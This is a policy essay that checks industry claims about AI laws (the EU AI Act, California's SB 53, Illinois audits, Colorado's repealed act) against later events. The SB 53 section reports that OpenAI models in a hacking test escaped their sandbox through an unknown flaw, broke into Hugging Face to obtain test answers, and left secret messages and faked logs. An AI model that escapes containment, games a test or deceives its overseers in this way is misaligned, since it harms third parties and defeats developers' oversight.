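A threat to leave is credible when complying would cost the company more than leaving. Meta could give up news in Canada and keep its Canadian users, so leaving was cheap. The state laws on frontier AI are different. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US market for AI (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Those lawmakers want the laws to matter, but even at half that share, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would lose far more by leaving than by publishing a safety framework or paying California's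 maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation. A legislator can reasonably give little weight to a threat to leave over disclosure rules. A threat to withhold a single product deserves more weight, because it costs the company less to carry out.

### The €31 billion estimate

In July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* He estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. He also estimated that a small business using a high-risk system might face costs of up to €400,000.

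Mueller had drawn on a study that the Commission had ordered and that researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, had worked on. Three of them, Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, replied that September in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. Their study had estimated that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system. They objected that Mueller had applied this percentage to all spending on AI, although the costly duties covered only high-risk systems, which the Commission put at 5% to 15% of the total. The 17% also assumed that a company started with none of the required measures, whereas many already tested their systems and kept records.

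The first objection matters most. If the whole estimate shrinks in proportion to the share of systems covered, €31 billion becomes between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion, and subtracting the work that companies already did would reduce it further. The CEPS researchers had an interest in defending their study, but that hardly matters because readers could check this objection against the proposal's text. Mueller's headline figure fails the first test because it applied to a much broader law than the Commission had proposed.

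The €31 billion estimate can't be tested as a forecast. The five years it covered ended in the summer of 2026, and by then the EU had not begun to apply the duties for high-risk systems, which it has since postponed. Companies have spent money preparing, but nobody can measure the full cost of duties that don't yet apply. The estimate was also made for a draft of the law, which weakens it as evidence for opponents who still quote it. Supporters who say that the predicted costs never arrived are overlooking the delay.

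### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 offers the best American evidence so far on whether frontier developers can comply with a safety law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. Its framework, published on December 19, 2025, 13 days before the law took effect, covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of a model. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic praised the law for giving developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. Compliance was clearly possible for Anthropic, which had written in 2024 that it already published and followed a safety plan. The law does not require companies to report their compliance costs, so outsiders can't test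 claims about expense.

It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required such a model to have extra safeguards against dangers such as deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI had released it without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards applied only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this independence.

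The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires only that a developer adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. The dispute also shows why the law is hard to enforce, since a developer that writes an unclear commitment can later choose the reading that suits it.

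Developers can also lighten their own obligations. According to National Law Review, SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version within 30 days of a material change. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. As with coke ovens, a low cost of compliance might therefore mean that companies are efficient or that they have promised less, but here the companies write the standard.

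The law had its first serious trial that summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated computer environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected it to the outside and reached the internet. They apparently broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

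Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers models that deceive their developers, but not in tests designed to elicit deception. The state's conclusion is open to dispute on this point, because Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs in a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. Someone would still have to show that the risk of a catastrophe had materially risen.

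Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation into the hack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, says Bonta was also watching whether AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, data security, privacy and other subjects. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that his earlier investigation of Elon Musk's company xAI concerned sexual images made without consent. That investigation is not a test of SB 53. Neither Nolan nor Mission Local reports any penalty under the law.

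Trade groups warned in 2025 that the 15-day reporting deadline might leave companies too little time to gather the facts. The hack did not test that warning, because the state did not treat it as reportable. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymized summary of incidents by January 1, 2027, and it may show whether anyone has had to meet the deadline.

The episode did test a different forecast. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California told Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction. Two years later, AI agents had escaped their developer's control and attacked another company, so the objection was wrong about loss of control. Critics could still call the worst dangers hypothetical, because none of the mass deaths or huge losses that SB 1047 aimed to prevent had occurred. Two of the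 eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill.

Wiener's claim to Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack also needs checking. The bill's final text defined safety incidents more broadly than SB 53 does, to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the hack met that last condition, just as it could under SB 53, so Wiener's claim is plausible but untestable. A former OpenAI employee's estimate that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years can't be tested either.

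Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* credits SB 53's success to its narrow scope, but adds that the law's value will depend on execution and on whether California updates its definitions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the law a critical first step but conclude that the state must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group whose report inspired the law and has since joined Anthropic, so their support for its approach is unsurprising and their criticism of its reporting rules is more persuasive. Since the hack, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have also called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

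### Can anyone audit a frontier developer?

Trade groups have argued that the AI audits Illinois will require from 2028 are not yet feasible. On May 20, 2026, Ninia Linero of TechNet told a legislative committee that the state would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress similarly called the requirement premature.

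This argument is correct that the United States had no national standard for auditing frontier developers and no body that certified auditors. Supporters of the law have made similar points about the field's immaturity. The NYU center wants auditors to improve their methods before 2028, and Singer and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its own system for evaluating AI. The argument also includes a forecast, which is that the audits won't work because of these gaps.

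How hard the audits will be depends on what the auditor must decide. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which a sponsor filed the day before Linero testified, required an auditor to report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its duties. These include publishing and following a safety framework. The auditor also had to describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible had real authority. The auditor did not have to decide whether the model was safe. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, sees this as a limitation because a developer could follow its framework exactly and still release something dangerous.

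TechNet therefore overstated the subjectivity. Financial auditors routinely decide whether an error is material and whether a company's controls work. TechNet's objection would apply much more strongly to a mandate to certify that models are safe. *Position* (2026) argues that testing a model's behavior cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. That is a reason to be cautious about such a mandate, but not about checking whether a company did what it promised.

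TechNet still has a point about vague frameworks. An auditor at OpenAI in February 2026 would have had to choose between OpenAI's reading of its framework and the Midas Project's, with no outside standard to go by. The NYU center quotes a typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", which can't be audited because no company could breach it. But developers write these documents, so a company that worries about subjective audits can replace "may" with "will" and define its thresholds, and a trade group with the same worry could urge its members to do so.

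The claim most resembles the refiners' complaint on the supply of auditors, because developers will depend on firms that may not yet exist. Some of the necessary skill exists. After the Hugging Face hack, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, investigated the incident with access to OpenAI. But OpenAI limited their review to activity from June 26 to July 13, though it had detected irregular behavior in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An Illinois auditor would have to examine internal controls, which is closer to what these researchers agreed to leave out.

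The amendment entitled the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. The developer could insist that the auditor keep them confidential and review them at the developer's offices. It could not hire an auditor with a financial interest in the company or make payment depend on the result. The auditor needed "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet that condition by hiring specialists, which is easier than building a factory to make a new fuel.

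The NYU center replies to the trade groups that the audit is modest and that the law gives everyone until 2028 to prepare. The delay helps only if people use it, but standards can arrive late, as they did in the EU, and auditing firms have little reason to invest until developers start asking for bids. CIO Dive reported on a California proposal to set up a system for third-party AI assessors, which one expert described as a first step toward required audits.

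Financial regulation suggests that the audits will happen but may cost more than supporters expect. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress required listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor check them. In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that companies would spend an average of $91,000 each on this work, not counting auditors' fees. Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, then surveyed 217 mostly large companies and reported an average total cost of $4.36 million in the first year. The two figures cover different work and different companies, and the association had an interest in a high number. Even so, the official estimate had given companies little idea of what to expect. Regulators replaced the original auditing standard with a less demanding one in 2007.

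Even a cost of $4.36 million would be less than 1% of the revenue of the smallest company that the Illinois law covers, so ruinous cost is unlikely, though a shortage of competent auditors is still possible. Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to pay for audits, both supported the bill. Their support goes against their financial interest, unless they expect the audits to burden smaller rivals more.

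The table gives each claim the mark that it has earned by December 2026.

| Claim | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Industry: cutting sulfur dioxide could cost $1,500 a ton | Permits cost about $150 | Not borne out |
| Refiners: the required biofuel is not for sale | Producers registered about 20,000 of 8.65 million gallons | Borne out |
| Meta: it would remove news in Canada | It did so in August 2023 | Borne out |
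| Altman: OpenAI might have to leave the EU | Lawmakers changed the draft, and OpenAI stayed | Untestable |
| OpenAI: SB 1047 would drive talent from California | Newsom vetoed the bill | Untestable |
| Mueller: the AI Act would cost €31 billion in five years | The EU had not applied the main duties by then | Untestable |
| Members of Congress: the dangers behind SB 1047 were hypothetical | Agents escaped and attacked a company, without mass harm | Not borne out on loss of control |
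| Trade groups: 15 days may be too short under SB 53 | No public report of a company having to meet the deadline | Untestable so far |
| TechNet: frontier audits lack national standards | True when TechNet made the claim | Borne out |
| Trade groups: the Illinois audits are premature | The audits begin in 2028 | Untestable so far |

Legislators can still turn the last claim into a testable prediction. The amendment required each developer to publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so it should be possible to count the published reports. A fair version might be: "By March 31, 2029, fewer than half of the large frontier developers that Illinois covers will have published an audit report that names its methods and states whether the developer complied." The trade groups were probably right if that happens and wrong if most developers publish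 such reports, although someone would still need to judge the reports' quality.

A postponement would make the prediction untestable again, and companies may ask for one, arguing that no auditors are ready. Illinois officials could prepare for that request by asking every covered developer in mid-2027 how many auditors it has approached, what they quoted and why it rejected any. A developer would have good evidence for a delay if it had sought bids and found nobody competent, but not if it had never asked.

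## Was industry right that the EU's AI standards would be late, and who made them late?

Companies that ask Illinois to postpone its audits will be able to point to Europe, where companies made a similar request about the EU AI Act and got much of the time they wanted. In July 2025 a group of European chief executives asked for a delay, partly because the technical standards were unfinished. The standards did arrive late, and a year later the EU postponed the duties that relied on them. But civil-society groups accused industry of causing the delay in the standards. If the groups were right, industry's objection was true but could still have been strategic.

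### How the high-risk duties depend on standards

The AI Act's main duties apply to providers of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. Providers must manage risks, check their data and make the systems accurate and secure, but the Act often doesn't specify how much is enough. Article 9, for example, requires the remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights to be "acceptable" without defining an acceptable level. Legislators left such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write and companies can follow as a recognized way to show compliance.

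The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations made up of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text, the public comments on it, and the national bodies vote. The Commission then checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

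Companies take part through the national bodies, which charge membership fees, appoint experts to JTC 21 and cast the votes. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. Four EU-funded organizations represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests on the committee but cannot vote.

Companies can comply with the law without using the standards, though usually at greater cost. The standards matter more to makers of certain regulated products, who may skip an outside assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards, or a substitute called common specifications, to every requirement. Smith writes in a newsletter article on the delay that when the EU set cybersecurity rules for radio equipment before the matching standards existed, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments until the standards gained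 legal effect in 2025.

The trade association DIGITALEUROPE claimed in 2026 that compliance was "not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and working authorities. That could be nearly true for a manufacturer that needed an outside assessor and couldn't find one, but it was an exaggeration for a company selling recruitment software, since most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products with or without standards.

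### The forecast and what happened

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for a law still under negotiation, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act, with most high-risk duties due to start in August 2026 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC say the work will run into 2026 |
| April–June 2025 | The Commission issues a new request with a deadline of August 2026 |
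| July 3, 2025 | Chief executives ask for a two-year pause |
| July 4, 2025 | The Commission refuses |
| November 19, 2025 | The Commission proposes a delay in its Digital Omnibus |
| July 27, 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| July 30, 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce the first finished standard |
| October 14, 2026 | That standard gains legal effect |

Nearly 50 chief executives signed the July letter, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They included the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and the French AI developer Mistral. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered the next day, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." He said the deadlines were in the law, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). He was right, but he didn't address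 whether the standards would exist by then. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had been more flexible, promising a decision by the end of August if the standards were not ready.

Four and a half months after the refusal, the Commission itself proposed the delay. The high-risk duties would start by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, or earlier if the Commission decided that enough standards and guidance were available. The Parliament and the member states removed the option of an earlier start and fixed the dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The December 2027 date applies to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring, and the August 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than originally planned, while the chief executives had asked for a 24-month delay.

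Industry correctly predicted that the standards would be late. By August 2, 2026, when most of the duties would have started, CEN and CENELEC had finished only one standard written to support the Act. It covered quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its systems compliant. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists October as the date it takes legal effect. The cybersecurity standard went out for public comment in May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, and is scheduled for publication in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

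Still, the companies deserve little credit for foresight. The standards bodies had told Euronews (2025) in April that the work would overrun. In September, JTC 21's secretariat projected that the first standards would arrive in the second half of 2026, in a presentation that the Council of the EU circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Strategic opponents and good-faith objectors could both read the same timetable, so the accuracy of the forecast is almost no evidence of which of the two was making it.

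### Was industry mainly responsible?

5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published on July 9 and signed by 43 organizations and nine individuals, opposed any delay. The signatories called industry's request "especially regrettable" because industry was "mainly responsible for delaying this process". Some of them were in a position to know, since the consumer group ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and 5Rights, a children's rights group, also takes part. But they had also been on one side of the committee's disputes, so they were not neutral.

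The letter gave no source for this charge. For the broader complaint that industry had too much influence, it cited *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory based on interviews with more than ten people active in the work. The investigation's best evidence of delay is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organization. An expert on the committee said that large American technology companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard. Others objected that it did not fit the Act, and the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

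The companies were wrong that ISO/IEC 42001 would suit the Act, and the Commission later rejected it because it addresses risk to the organization, whereas the Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and rights. But adopting a finished standard would have been faster than writing a new one, so the companies' push for it looks more like an attempt to get a lighter standard than an attempt to cause delay. Some interviewees suspected deliberate delay, and the Observatory reported this as a suspicion. The July letter, which the Observatory also signed, later stated outright that industry was mainly to blame.

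The quality management standard was also the first to be finished. Without the fight over ISO/IEC 42001, companies might have had that standard a year earlier, but they would probably still have been waiting for the risk management and cybersecurity standards.

Membership figures do not settle the question either. The Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to belong to JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies (55% together), while 9% came from civil society. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts in a March 2025 questionnaire. Both methods are weak. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their membership, which would inflate the Observatory's figure, and some of the questionnaire's "independents" may be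 consultants whom the Observatory would count with industry.

The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. If it were exactly 200, and the Observatory had correctly classified the 143 it covered, the share from corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%. Influence also depends on who does the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that at most five people write the standards, and the Observatory found that Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations. But industry dominance is not evidence that industry caused the delay, because a dominant industry could use its power to pass weak standards quickly.

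### Other causes of the delay

The Commission's timetable left no room for delay. Its first request came more than a year before the Act was final, so JTC 21 began drafting standards for a law that could still change. The Commission issued a request matching the final text at least eight months after the EU published the Act. The new deadline fell in the same month the duties were due to start, so companies would have had no time to apply the standards even if they had arrived on time. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, 21 months after its first request, it found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope.

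The Commission also wanted standards on matters that had no established practice, as Smith points out. According to the presentation to the Council, many of the experts had never drafted a standard, and building consensus among different groups takes time. Civil-society groups had good reasons for wanting wider participation, but that participation caused some of the delay.

EU standards are often late even in fields without a political fight like the one over AI. Smith reports that the revision of the main cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. If standards are often late when nobody obstructs them, the delay to the AI standards is weak evidence of obstruction.

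In the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed the missing standards, but also late guidance, the lack of common specifications and delays in setting up national authorities. Governments and the Commission were responsible for the last three. Some postponement might have been necessary even if JTC 21 had finished on time.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up by cutting stages from the procedure and giving the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. In cases like this, obstruction is hard to tell apart from legitimate insistence on a proper process, since both slow the work down.

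Industry probably caused part of the delay, mainly on quality management, but the public record doesn't show that it was mainly responsible. Proving that would require knowing who blocked which draft. CEN and CENELEC do not publish working documents, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else took part. The Commission has also argued that releasing such papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the Observatory's complaint on November 25 without finding maladministration, but that decision concerned the Commission's oversight of the process, so it doesn't settle whether the companies were at fault.

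The companies accused and the companies that complained were also mostly different. The Observatory's report concentrates on Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google and Huawei, and none of them is on the list of signatories in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*. Philips is one of the few companies named in both documents. Other signatories may have had staff on the committee, since more than half of the corporate representatives the Observatory found were European. But the chief executive of an airline or a supermarket chain could sincerely complain about a delay that an American software company had helped to cause.

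### Did the remedy match the complaint?

An objector's demands can reveal more than its complaint, because objectors can use a true complaint to justify unrelated demands. To check, a legislator can state the complaint in one sentence, work out the smallest change that would fix the problem, and compare each demand with that change. The complaint here was that the standards would arrive too late for companies to use them. The smallest fix would be to start the duties some months after the standards became available.

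The 2025 letter went further. The chief executives wanted the two years for "reasonable implementation by companies" and also for "further simplification of the new rules". Late standards explain the first purpose but not the second, since anyone who wanted simpler rules would still want them once the standards were finished. The signatories stated both purposes openly, so they were not passing off one as the other, but the Commission would have met only half of their request by fixing the timetable alone.

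DIGITALEUROPE, which says it represents more than 56,000 businesses, more carefully separated the postponement from changes to the Act's substance. Its *AI omnibus* (February 16, 2026) asked for the postponement to become a law of its own, which legislators could pass quickly before debating the other changes without a deadline. It attributed the delay in the standards to the newness and complexity of the subject, and to the fact that work on them could begin in earnest only after the Act's adoption. It did not mention the fight over ISO/IEC 42001.

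Separating the demands made them easier to judge, which counts in the association's favor, but it was also good tactics. While the delay and the other changes were in one bill, legislators who pushed for deeper cuts risked missing the August 2026 deadline. If the delay had passed separately, industry would have had more time to argue for those cuts while the duties were suspended. Legislators kept everything in one bill and adopted it less than eight months after the Commission's proposal. The table compares some of DIGITALEUROPE's demands with the result.

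| Demand | Would it cure the lateness? | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start the high-risk duties in December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes | Granted |
| Allow 12 more months for transparency duties, because guidance on them was late too | Yes, for a similar fault | Four months, for marking the output of generative systems already on the market |
| Move AI in all regulated products into the laws for each sector | Partly, by making it easier to fit AI standards to existing product standards | Granted for machinery |
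| End the registration of AI systems in EU and national databases | No | Registration kept, with less information for systems judged not to be high-risk |
| Replace assessments of effects on fundamental rights with data protection assessments | No | Kept, but companies may refer to work already done |
| Delete the Commission's power to write common specifications | No, it would remove a fallback | Kept |

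DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to remove regulators' access to source code and the requirement to put the CE mark, the EU's sign of product compliance, on high-risk AI systems. Both demands may have merit, but neither depends on when the standards arrive.

Of industry's demands, the one about common specifications is least consistent with its complaint that standards would be late. The Commission can write common specifications as a fallback when standards are missing or inadequate, which would let some manufacturers use the cheaper route without an outside assessor again. DIGITALEUROPE argued that a parallel set of specifications would discourage investment in harmonised standards. That argument is coherent, but a company mainly worried about having no standards to follow would normally want a fallback. The dispute changed little, because the Commission had no plans to write common specifications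 unless the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

The Commission's original mechanism, which tied the start date to the standards being ready, fit industry's complaint about late standards better than fixed dates do. DIGITALEUROPE called the idea "conceptually sound" but preferred the certainty of fixed dates. It objected that the duties could start six months after the Commission's decision, whereas companies typically need at least 12 months after a standard gains legal effect. The preference is reasonable, but it guaranteed the longest delay on offer. Fixed dates do help supporters of the Act by giving companies less reason to slow the standards. Under the readiness mechanism, a company that wanted a later start could have gained by slowing them, at least until the final dates. With fixed dates, it gains only if legislators agree to another extension.

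Legislators may well receive a request for another delay. The quality management standard gained legal effect about two and a half months after it was announced. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 as planned and takes as long, companies will have about eight months to apply it before December, four fewer than DIGITALEUROPE says they need. Legislators could ask DIGITALEUROPE now which missing standards would justify another delay, and for how long. They could also check whether companies have started to use the existing standard.

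### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The chief executives also wanted to pause the duties due to start in August 2025 for general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots. No harmonised standards existed for these duties. The Act relied instead on a voluntary Code of Practice, which experts appointed by the Commission began drafting in September 2024. In their letter, the chief executives complained, correctly, that the code had not yet appeared. The final text came out later that July.

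The code was late by weeks or months, but the companies asked for a two-year pause, which was far out of proportion to the delay. The duties started on schedule, but according to Regnier in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025), enforcement would begin only in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones. Companies therefore had at least a year to apply the code before facing penalties. Asking for enough time between publication and enforcement would have matched the complaint. A two-year pause would also have suspended duties for developers that were ready to meet them.

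Several sides lobbied over the code's content. The Commission received 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organizations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. The chairs who led the drafting held workshops for model developers only. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies used their position to weaken the rules. Kroet reports that technology companies, publishers and rights-holders were all worried about the draft, including its treatment of copyright. These complaints show that the developers' special access had not given them everything they wanted, but not that the code was balanced.

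Signing a code of practice offers some legal benefit, though less than some lawyers suggested. King & Spalding (2025) told clients that signatories would have a "rebuttable presumption of conformity". In the 2026 amendment, legislators stated that codes of practice do not grant this presumption, although developers may show that they comply by relying on a code that the Commission has found adequate. The duties apply to every developer that sells in the EU, whether or not it signs.

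OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not bound by the code's particular commitments, but it must still comply with the Act. A company that refused because it thought the code required more than the law would then show compliance in its own way. One that opposed the law itself would have less reason to offer an alternative. Useful evidence of a company's motive is therefore what it publishes about its models after refusing, and whether that meets the Act's requirements, which the Commission can now enforce for new models.

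A partial signature is more informative than a refusal because it shows which commitments a company will accept. By signing the safety chapter, xAI made it harder to argue later that Europe's safety rules for advanced models are unworkable. xAI still has to meet the Act's duties on copyright and training data information, so officials can ask which parts of the other chapters it would have signed with different wording.

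## What can be learned from Colorado, whose law was repealed before it took effect?

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Colorado postponed similar duties and then repealed them 47 days before they were due to start. By then the governor, the attorney general, several mayors and the law's own sponsor had all called for changes. Their agreement is weaker evidence than usual that the critics were right, because they wanted different changes and legislators deleted several duties that the industry's own proposals would have kept.

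### From signing to repeal

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 24-205 on April 10, 2024, and the legislature passed it on May 8, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Rodriguez had written it alongside an identical bill in Connecticut. As Colorado's final votes approached, Connecticut's governor threatened to veto that state's version, so Rodriguez had to either drop his bill or go ahead alone. He went ahead, although Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted a task force instead, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

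Polis signed the bill on May 17 "with reservations". He warned of a "complex compliance regime" and a patchwork of state rules, and asked legislators to amend the law before it was due to take effect in February 2026. That June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez signed an open letter seeking amendments, according to Complete Colorado (2026), a news site run by the free-market Independence Institute. They wanted the law to cover only the riskiest systems, to regulate developers more than the small firms that use their software, and to send consumers' appeals to the attorney general.

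A state task force then collected proposals and, in its February 2025 report, sorted them into four groups, from apparent consensus to firm disagreement. Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing* noted that there were few areas of consensus. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in the regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, they agreed only to move the law's start date to June 30, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). A new working group, which included the governor's and attorney general's offices, published another proposal on March 17, 2026.

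In April, xAI sued in federal court, claiming that parts of the law violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is an advocacy group that supported stronger rules. The US Department of Justice, part of an administration that wanted to displace state AI laws, moved to join the case.

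Weiser and xAI jointly asked the judge to pause enforcement, and the judge agreed on April 27. The pause is therefore little evidence of whether xAI's constitutional arguments were right. It also covered any replacement law passed that session, and was to last until two weeks after the judge ruled on a motion xAI had not yet filed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

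Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1 and passed it on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. The lawsuit can't have started the rewrite, because the working group published its proposal before xAI sued. The suit may have influenced what legislators deleted, since the new law dropped the rules on algorithmic discrimination that xAI had mainly attacked. If those rules were xAI's real objection, their repeal should have ended or narrowed the dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that xAI had signaled it would seek a new injunction anyway. Any remaining objection should appear in whatever xAI argued against the narrower law.

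### The objections, and who made them

The most common complaint was that the law covered too much. It applied to "high-risk" systems, which made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, important decisions about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or government services. TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy think tank, warned legislators before the special session that the law could sweep in "everyday, low-risk tools".

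The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) only partly supports the objection that the law covered ordinary software. It excluded calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and many other tools unless they were a substantial factor in one of the listed decisions. But it defined "substantial factor" loosely, to include AI output that assisted in a decision and was capable of altering the outcome. Software that summarized interviews for a hiring manager might well have met that definition, so the critics had found a real fault.

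Some critics focused on the wrong definition. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez worried that the law defined AI too broadly. A coalition of 13 unions, civil-rights groups and consumer groups replied in the *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter* that this definition hardly mattered, because the only duty that applied to AI systems in general was to tell people they were dealing with one. The coalition was right about the duties, but it overstated the point by claiming that the term appeared only once in the law.

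Developers and deployers (those who use the systems) also had to take reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. In December 2024, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would have to predict how customers might use their products. The Colorado Technology Association's *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), the groups' line-by-line draft, would have limited the duty to known risks. The coalition, by contrast, disliked the duty because it feared that AI would be held to a laxer standard than under existing civil-rights law, which prohibits discrimination however careful a company has been.

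The law also required deployers to assess each system's impact at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The three industry groups thought it unnecessarily burdensome to repeat an assessment when a system hadn't materially changed, or to do more than one a year.

TechFreedom predicted that the costs would fall hardest on small and mid-sized businesses. The law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the assessments, the risk-management program and the public statement about their systems if they met conditions such as not training the system on their own data. Exempt deployers would still have had to take reasonable care, notify people and handle appeals. The objection was therefore strongest for firms just above the limit and for small firms that trained a system on their own records. The coalition thought the 50-employee limit was far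 too high compared with those in other civil-rights and labor laws.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to the whole bill and urged Governor Polis to veto it, arguing that nobody had analyzed the gaps in existing law before the sponsors introduced it. That is a fair objection to raise about any bill, but the Chamber asked for no remedy other than a veto.

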